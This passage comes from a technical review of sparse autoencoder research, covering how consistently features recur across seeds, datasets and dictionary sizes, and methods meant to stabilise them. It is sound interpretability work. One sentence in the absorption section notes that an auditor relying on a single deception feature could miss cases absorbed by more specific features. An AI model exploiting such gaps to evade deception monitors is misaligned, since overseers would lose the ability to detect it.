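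These scores reflect well-chosen settings rather than typical ones, because Song and colleagues trained several versions of each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK version had 20 active features per token, the fewest they tried. Agreement was also much lower for rare features than for common ones. Features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

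Their theory gives conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. Both must reconstruct the data almost perfectly, and no two sparse combinations of features may produce the same activation. The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. The theorem they adapt guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of

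$$n=k\binom{F}{k}^{2}$$

examples, where $F$ is the dictionary size. For 16,384 features and $k=20$, that is about $10^{133}$ examples, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues accordingly treat their scores as evidence of approximate agreement, not as proof that the dictionary is unique.

In experiments with artificial data, SAEs trained with different seeds agreed most when the dictionary size and $k$ matched the true number of features and the true sparsity. With 160 dictionary features for 80 true ones, the SAEs recovered the true features well (0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because each run could choose among several near-copies. With 80 dictionary features for 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

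In another of these experiments, TopK SAEs recovered 16 true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. Because the data had only eight dimensions, random directions matched one-to-one with the true features would score nearly 0.6. The ReLU SAEs had therefore learned little about the true features.

ReLU SAEs also had the lowest agreement on Pythia-160M, at 0.47, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Dead features, which never fire, probably explain much of this disagreement. They receive little training and stay close to their random starting directions, so they lower the average. Song and colleagues report many dead or very rare features in their ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many dead features in theirs, because dead features would count as unstable and fewer than 1% of the features were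 unstable. If this explanation is right, the ranking depends on how well the training procedure keeps features active. A direct test would compare ReLU and TopK SAEs using only features that fire.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from six measurements of each feature in a single SAE: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the size of its encoder weights, its encoder bias, and how crowded it is. Crowding is the average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

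They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70M. They labeled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.869 with all six measurements, 0.816 with crowding alone, and 0.610 with firing frequency alone. Frequency may do poorly here partly because they excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and Song and colleagues found the lowest agreement among rare features.

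An AUROC of 0.869 is probably too high an estimate for features in general. The test left out every feature that matched in only one of the two other runs, and these are the hardest to classify. On Pythia-160M, these and the rarely firing features made up about a fifth of the dictionary. The AUROC for crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857 in a check with five seeds, but requiring agreement across four other runs also removes more of the features that match in only some runs.

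The predictor works on some other models without retraining. Fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored within 0.012 of predictors fitted on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It also did poorly, scoring 0.697, when they fitted it after 50 million tokens of training and applied it after a billion. A researcher could use it to choose which features to check with more seeds, but not to replace those checks.

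Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected. They had reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. One possible reason for the result is that crowded regions contain important concepts that need many features in every run. Another is that crowding makes it easier to find some direction above the 0.7 threshold, even if it belongs to a different feature. The activations of matched pairs are evidence against this second explanation, since their typical correlation was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the stable features, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

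### Why the published rates differ

The studies report recurrence rates from 30% to more than 90%. At the high end, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning. An average of 14 of the 15 features (93%) matched across five seeds.

| Network | Features | What counts as recurring | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
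| ORZ-7B, a reasoning model | 15 | One-to-one match in another run | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction in another run, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Nearest decoder direction in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner for encoder and decoder | 30% |

All five rates use a cosine threshold of 0.7, but they define recurrence differently. The same GPT-2 data give 75% when averaged over runs and 52% when only features that recur in almost every run are counted. Lim and colleagues require a match in both of two other runs, a standard between these two. It would give roughly 65–72% on the same data, judging from the mean and the shares of stable and unstable features. Their own GPT-2 SAEs, which had a smaller dictionary, a neighboring layer and half as much training,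 scored 57%. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder to match, which can only lower the rate.

The number of active features, $k$, has the most consistent effect on agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK SAEs agree less when $k$ is larger. On Pythia-70M, the share of stable features fell from 64% at $k=64$ to 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$, half the number of dimensions in the model's activations.

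Features usually recur less often across seeds in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of features with a match fell from 92% for SAEs with 512 features to 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had twice as many active features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. Dictionary size alone therefore can't explain why Llama 3 8B has the lowest rate in the table, since the model and the layer differ too.

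Training length affects stability most in short runs. Among the features that Lim and colleagues labeled at $k=64$, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A low stability rate from a short run may therefore reflect the amount of training more than the network.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match. Independent runs, with both new data and new starting weights, might agree less.

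### What a few seeds can establish

Most researchers can't train 96 SAEs, and two or three runs reveal little about any single feature. If a feature's reappearance probability is $p$, it has a match in all of $n$ other runs with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}.$$

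| Other runs, all with a match | Lower bound on the reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

A feature that has a match in both of two other runs could still appear in fewer than a quarter of all runs. Showing that a feature recurs at least 95% of the time takes 59 matches in a row. Even with 95 other runs, a feature that just qualifies as stable, with 91 matches, has a lower bound of about 0.91 on its reappearance probability. Likewise, a feature with no match in two other runs could still have a reappearance probability as high as 0.78.

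The bound applies to a feature chosen in advance. If a researcher starts with 10,000 features that each have a reappearance probability of 0.5, about 2,500 of them will have a match in both of two other runs. Calling those 2,500 stable because they passed the test would be a mistake, since each still has a reappearance probability of only 0.5.

A small number of runs is more informative when the distribution of reappearance probabilities is known. In the main GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, 52% of features are stable. By the same calculation from their averages as before, 70–78% of features with a match in two given runs would be stable, but at least a fifth would still fall short of the 95% standard. The calculation also requires the distribution for the SAE in question, which usually isn't known.

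An average over the whole dictionary needs fewer runs because it combines thousands of features. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs gave a stable average for a fixed setting. The error bars on that average still have to include differences between runs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the agreement between two dictionaries by treating the evaluation documents as a random sample. Adding documents narrows these intervals, but they hold the trained SAEs fixed, so they don't show how much the agreement would change with another pair of seeds.

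## Why dictionaries differ between runs, and training methods meant to stabilize them

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn different features for several reasons. Training may have stopped too early. Each run may have reached a different local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Or several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, in which case the target is not identifiable and even perfect training could produce any of them.

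Short training explains only part of the disagreement, since the unstable share of GPT-2 features leveled off near 8% even after 10 billion tokens. Artificial data with known features can help separate the other two causes. *Beyond SAEs* uses 768-dimensional data with about 60 features active at a time. When the data had 3,072 true features, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average cosine of 0.98. The average fell to 0.81 with 6,144 true features and to 0.18 with 12,288, barely above the level for random directions. A procedure that replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for every activation recovered the features almost perfectly in all three cases, so the SAEs had failed to find features that the data determined.

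A real network might not determine its features so clearly. Nobody knows its true features, so the best available guide is the theory of when a unique answer exists.

### When sparse coding has a single answer

Even two runs that learn the same dictionary can encode the same activation differently. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) and also (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, 0.6). Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK SAE with $k=2$ has the same loss for both. A penalty on the sum of the feature activations would favor the second code, whose sum is 2 rather than 2.8.

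Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow a condition from compressed sensing that rules out such ties. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, the condition requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$ and some $\delta$ below 1. In other words, adding up a few features must roughly preserve the length of the code. Now suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with $k$ active features, produce the same activation. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If the condition holds for codes with up to $2k$ active features, the left-hand inequality forces $z=z'$. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). The dictionary turns this into zero, so the condition fails.

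Nobody can check the condition for every combination of features, because with 4,096 features and $k=40$ there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs then learn nearly the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from the order and signs of the features, if both reconstruct almost every model activation well and the features fire in varied combinations and amounts. If two features always fired together, for example, nothing in the data would separate them.

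Ordinary SAEs fall short of these requirements in several ways:

- Activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite features to cover both ends of an axis. A code that activates both equally adds up to zero, which violates the condition.
- Nothing in the usual loss keeps features that fire together from pointing in similar directions.
- The encoder applies one linear step and then a cutoff, which often misses the best code even when the dictionary is right.
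- Reconstruction is far from perfect. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, while the theorem promises exact agreement only as the error approaches zero.

Nelson and colleagues tried to fix the first three problems one at a time. They let activations be negative, then added a penalty on overlap between features likely to fire together, then gave the encoder five steps instead of one. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features, the results were:

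| Version | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Overlap in which features fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative activations accounted for all of the improvement in agreement but raised the error by about 7%. The penalty brought the dictionary closer to meeting the theorem's condition, but agreement between seeds fell slightly. The version with the five-step encoder had the best reconstruction and the lowest agreement, even though it had reached a matched cosine of 0.999 on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main remaining obstacle for this version, which again suggests local optima. Their artificial data also favored the new designs over TopK because the true activations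 were both positive and negative.

### Ambiguity within a subspace

Parts of a dictionary can be identifiable while others are ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this using 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of them could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly. The features for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, although the subspaces they occupied agreed more than chance would predict. When several of the 20 directions are active, their sum is a point in the plane that many other pairs of directions can also produce.

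Ambiguity within the plane probably explains only part of the low figure. A cosine of 0.7 allows a match up to 46 degrees away on either side, so two random directions in the plane would match 25% of the time. If each run had placed five random directions in the plane, 77% would have had a match. The SAEs seem to have learned few features that lay cleanly in the plane, perhaps because they mixed the plane with other directions.

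The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable features there occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still well over half of the 768, so the region they share has far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The region does recur across seeds, however. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. They caution that their experiments identify one way instability can arise but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable feature.

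Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that some concepts occupy several dimensions, so more than one set of SAE features can describe them, and differences between seeds are to be expected. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle. Three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point with at most two active at once. Three features halfway between those can do the same, yet no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. If the points are spread evenly, penalizing large activations doesn't favor either set, because both need the same total activation on average.

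A penalty helps when the ambiguity concerns a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies ten language models in which a few extremely large activations cause one direction to carry 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. TopK SAEs often reconstruct this direction from several features that are tilted away from it and whose perpendicular components cancel. These features differ between runs. Deleting one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so they dominate rankings of importance. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

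This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features matter more, because the tilted features make up only about 1% of the dictionary and so hardly affect a comparison of random samples.

Adding a penalty on the sum of activations to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 GPT-2 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward also raised the top-50 share, to 73–99.5% in the affected models. This reduced the reconstruction error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 4.9% in the other models tested. But across the whole dictionary, the share of features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. The dominant direction therefore explains why the most important features were unstable, but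 not why many others still have no match.

Some unstable features may not belong to a recurring subspace. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAE features from a model that predicts protein structures. Four features fired on zinc-binding amino acids, and a fifth on a particular histidine in a motif found in kinases, a family of enzymes. Protein annotations supported all five interpretations. None of the five was stable, with mean matched cosines of 0.21–0.41 in two other runs. Their subspaces didn't recur either, scoring 0.13 on a measure of subspace stability, compared with 0.36 for features that detect single amino acids.

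Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that five features are too few for a general conclusion. Their SAEs also had $k = 256$ features active at once in a 384-dimensional space, and Lim and colleagues found that stability collapses when $k$ is as low as half the number of dimensions. The result is still a reason not to discard features just because they are unstable, since a stability filter would have removed all five.

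### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

The best-known remedy restricts where decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centers. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a short distance away from its average:

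$$D=WC+\Lambda.$$

Here the rows of $D$ are the decoder directions and the rows of $C$ are the centers. Each row of $W$ has nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ contains the small deviations. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a mean matched cosine of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. It explained 89.3% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 89.5%, so agreement seemed to improve with almost no loss in explained variance.

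Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the agreement to the starting weights. The published code initializes $W$ as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, which places every decoder direction exactly on a k-means center. All runs use the same centers, so their decoders are identical before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random directions.

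To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. The distances below are 1 minus the mean matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement:

| Version | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
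| Archetypal SAE, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the k-means start, which used no constraint, agreed most closely between runs on both networks. On Pythia-160M, the constraint also greatly reduced reconstruction quality.

Brzozowski and Chung then ran the opposite test, starting archetypal SAEs from different random weights. Over 50 million tokens, the distance between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary SAEs fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. They propose calling a method stabilizing only if runs that start apart move closer together, which requires measuring the distance throughout training, not just at the end.

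They also found that cosine can exaggerate agreement. Activations often have a large average, which carries over to the k-means centers. Before they subtracted this average, pairs of centers had a mean cosine of 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on DINOv2, and afterward both values were close to zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardized the activations, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own tests subtract the average, so this second problem doesn't affect the results in the table.

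An unconstrained SAE reproduces the effect, which is strong evidence against the original stability claim. The evidence against archetypal SAEs in general is weaker, because Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one small language model and images from a single category, rabbits, and didn't search for better settings. They are also developing a competing method. Fel and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

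Fel and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on agreement between runs. They made collages of known objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. The relaxed archetypal SAEs averaged 94–96% accuracy across four vision models, compared with 81–83% for TopK SAEs. This is better evidence of finding structure than agreement between runs, though an ordinary SAE initialized with k-means would be a fairer comparison here too.

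Shared starting weights can also create agreement by accident. This may have happened with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose learned had all begun from the same seed. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that introduced them, suggests matching features across adjacent layers. A simple check on such matches is to count how often matched features have the same index number, since in dictionaries of the same size, feature 5,000 would have started from the same direction in every layer. With 16,384 features and unrelated starting weights, matched features would have the same number in about one in 16,384 pairs. A much higher rate would mean that the starting weights still influence the matches.

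### Constraints on the weights and on the order of features

The competing method links each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the inner product of the two to equal 1. When an activation consists of 3 times a feature's decoder direction, the encoder then reads exactly 3 before adding the bias. Training adjusts a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder weights $e$ from it and the decoder direction $d$:

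$$e=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d .$$

Multiplying both sides by $d$ gives $e\cdot d=1$ for any $a$.

Aligned SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They also agreed more across seeds, and this difference appeared early in training, but Brzozowski and Chung show the gain in agreement only in a chart. Part of that gain may come from aligned training nearly eliminating dead features. Dead features lower the average agreement, so having fewer of them can raise it even if the other features recur no more often.

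*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met a strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left roughly 90% of the dictionary's features dead. At $k=40$, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained live. If 35% of those were shared, about 600 features were shared, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an unpenalized SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones.

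The baseline in that study was unusually poor. Under the looser rule, which requires only a decoder cosine above 0.7, the share rose from under 10% to about 50%. Lim and colleagues found 64% in ordinary TopK SAEs half as large on the same model. The surviving features were more useful for steering. Adding a feature's direction during text generation changed the output in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% for the unpenalized SAE. This comparison included only features for which a language model could write a valid explanation.

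Another approach puts the features in a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), Wang, Quach and colleagues train the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Matching scores ignore order, so any improvement in them has to come from changing which features the SAE learns. Principal component analysis similarly uses order to select one set of factors from the infinitely many that span the same subspace. The first component must capture as much variance as possible, then the second as much of the remainder, and so on, which determines the set unless some variances are equal.

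In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, HierarchicalTopK, which also trains nested groups of features, had less than a third as many unstable features as an ordinary TopK SAE but explained slightly less of the variance.

### Combining runs and replacing the encoder

Ensembling combines different runs instead of trying to make them agree. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) joins the dictionaries of several independently initialized SAEs. Simple joining keeps every feature, including those found in only one run, so the dictionary grows with each SAE.

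Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary at its original size. They pooled the features of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature recurs. They then started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly. Their method is close to the consensus procedure that gene researchers use. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and performed about as well on a standard set of interpretability benchmarks. An SAE built from the least reproducible features reconstructed much worse.

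A modest number of source SAEs was enough, and training them takes most of the compute. The pooled SAE is more stable partly because Gerasimov and colleagues selected features that recurred. Its good reconstruction is more informative, because the selection didn't guarantee it. The brief training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

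The classical sparse coding procedure in *Beyond SAEs* changes training more fundamentally by removing the encoder. For each activation, it searches in many small steps for the nonnegative code that best balances reconstruction error against total feature activation. The penalty on total feature activation makes the selected features' values too small, so a second optimization refits them without it. The procedure then updates the dictionary, with an added penalty when features that fire together point in nearly the same direction.

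Careful coding is used because poor codes lead to wrong updates to the dictionary. In the artificial data with 3,072 true features, optimizing each code while keeping a trained TopK dictionary fixed raised the explained variance from 0.81 to 0.92. With 12,288 features, better codes barely helped because the dictionary was already wrong, so careful coding has to start during training.

Across four settings with real vision and language models, the procedure's dictionaries agreed 17.6% more between seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations agreed 35.9% more. The procedure requires more computation than an ordinary encoder, which produces a code in a single step.

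### Agreement that comes from the restriction

Some methods add agreement between SAEs to the training objective. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs in parallel and penalize them for learning different features. Agreement between these SAEs can't count as independent evidence, because the penalty pushes them to converge on any dictionary that reconstructs well. A fairer test would compare SAEs from two separately trained groups.

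When runs start independently, their agreement is some evidence that they have found the true features. In the artificial data of *Beyond SAEs*, the methods and settings with higher agreement between seeds also recovered the true dictionary better, with a correlation of 0.90. But a shared start or a tight constraint can raise agreement without bringing the dictionary closer to the true features. In the days-of-the-week example, a rule that always places one feature at 0 degrees and the others 120 degrees apart would make every run agree perfectly, even though nothing in the network favors that angle.

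## Recurrence across training data, dictionary sizes and models

Most seed studies keep the training text, dictionary size and model fixed. But another team may train its SAE on different text, choose a larger dictionary, or study the next version of the model. A feature that recurs after one of these changes may not recur after the others.

### Less training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller runs used a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from text streamed through each network.

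The extra data improved reconstruction only slightly. The reconstruction score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale from 0 (replacing the activation with zeros) to 1 (the original model). For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the reference scored 0.007 higher than the 5-million runs and 0.002 higher than the 50-million runs.

Far fewer features matched. The table gives the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for encoders and decoders:

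| Network and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The runs on less data probably also had less training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they fixed the number of optimization steps, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements are hard to reconcile, because five million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs made a hundredth as many updates, some of the rise from 2% to 29% comes from longer training rather than more varied data. Lim and colleagues saw a similar rise in agreement with longer training.

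It also isn't clear whether the compared runs started from the same weights. In two of the three matched features that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs (2,782 in one example and 1,507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent.

Shared starting weights would inflate the agreement, as they may have in Gemma Scope. Ghosh and colleagues also found that after 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK features, although only 2% were close matches. They conclude that recognizable counterparts emerge early in training, but if the starting weights were shared, some of those counterparts could be left over from them.

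If the seeds did differ, some of the 71% of features without a close match at 50 million would be ones that differ between any two runs, regardless of the amount of data. Either way, the 29% is hard to interpret without the match rate between two full 500-million runs from different seeds. If that rate were 35%, a tenth of the data would be nearly enough to find the reproducible features, but if it were 90%, most of them would still be missing. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only runs of equal length when they varied the amount of training.

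Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a run on a fixed fraction of the data will learn the same features as a run on all of it, as the amount of data grows without limit. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and training objective, and give the same weight to each kind of activation.
2. With enough data, the average loss on either sample approaches the loss over the whole distribution, for all settings of the weights.
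3. Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every solution with the lowest loss over the whole distribution has the same features, apart from their order.

The proof is that both runs approach the lowest loss, which only one set of features achieves. A researcher can ensure that the first assumption holds, and random sampling makes the second plausible. Seed studies call the third and fourth into question. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

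Choosing activations for variety violates the first assumption. Ghosh and colleagues tried a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activations were 29% longer on average than the full stream. SAEs trained on them reconstructed worse than SAEs trained on random samples, but their features got better automatic interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A higher interpretability score can therefore come from the choice of training data.

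### Different text

Changing the training dataset can reduce the share of matching features more than changing the seed. In GPT-2 SAEs with 12,288 features, about 55% of features had a match when only the seed changed. When only the dataset changed, 29% had a match between RedPajama and the Pile, two broad collections that draw heavily on the web, and 6% had a match between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. The SAEs trained on different datasets shared a seed, which should have raised their agreement if it had any effect.

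Some of this drop is unavoidable, since an SAE trained on children's stories can't learn a feature for legal citations. Counting only features that fire on both kinds of text would show how much disagreement remains. The SAEs trained on web text still reconstructed activations from other web text fairly well, although they damaged the model's predictions two to three times as much as on their own text. As with the smaller data budgets, SAEs could reconstruct activations similarly well without learning the same features. All of these figures come from one layer of one small model, with nearest-neighbor matching.

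Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested whether training on some texts makes SAEs more stable across seeds. They suspected that text unlike the network's own training data leads to unreliable features, so they had each network generate text from only the marker that opens a document. They trained two SAEs from different seeds on each kind of text and counted the one-to-one decoder matches above 0.7.

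On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of the features matched with the network's own text, compared with 13–22% for three collections of instructions and answers. The advantage nearly vanished on Pythia-1.4B, where the network's own text and two of the instruction collections all gave 71%, and only the third was lower, at 61%. Ordinary web text did at least as well in most cases:

| Network | The Pile | Network's own text | FineWeb |
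|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.1% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 38.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues write that their generated text had lower agreement than FineWeb for all models, but for GPT-2 its agreement was slightly higher. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of a point or less mean little. The drop from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B is much larger, but it can't be attributed to model size alone, because the SAEs for the 8B model also had 80 active features instead of 48 and a learning rate less than a third as high. More active features reduce agreement, and a lower learning rate may have left training less complete.

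None of these percentages measures how well features match across texts. SAEs trained on one kind of text could agree perfectly across seeds and still learn features that appear with no other text. Measuring both effects would require training SAEs with several seeds on each text and matching every pair.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma-2-2B SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Such splits are easy to interpret if someone notices that both features belong to the same concept.

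Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction $p$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length 1. Its activation for "short" is then $p+c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction must activate both to reconstruct this, for a total activation of 2. If its "short" feature instead points along $p+c$, the SAE can switch off the "starts with S" feature for this word and still reconstruct the activation exactly, using one feature with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Training for sparsity therefore favors the second solution, even though its "starts with S" feature now has an unexplained exception.

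Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial features. One appeared in 25% of the inputs, and a second appeared in 5%, always with the first. The SAE's version of the first feature had the right decoder direction but fired only when the second was absent, so it missed a fifth of its cases. The decoder direction for the first feature would still have a cosine of 1 with its counterpart in a dictionary that had no absorption. The second feature's would have a cosine of 0.71 with its counterpart, just enough to pass the usual threshold for a match.

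They found the same pattern in real SAEs. One Gemma-2-2B SAE has a feature that fires on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A feature specific to that word fires instead. To see which feature carried the first-letter information, they had the model name the first letter of "short" and deleted features one at a time. Deleting the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction.

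Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. An auditor who relies on a single deception feature could therefore miss cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. Finding the deception feature in every dictionary wouldn't rule this out, because it might have different exceptions in each one.

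### Moving features between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE could provide a definitive list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further.

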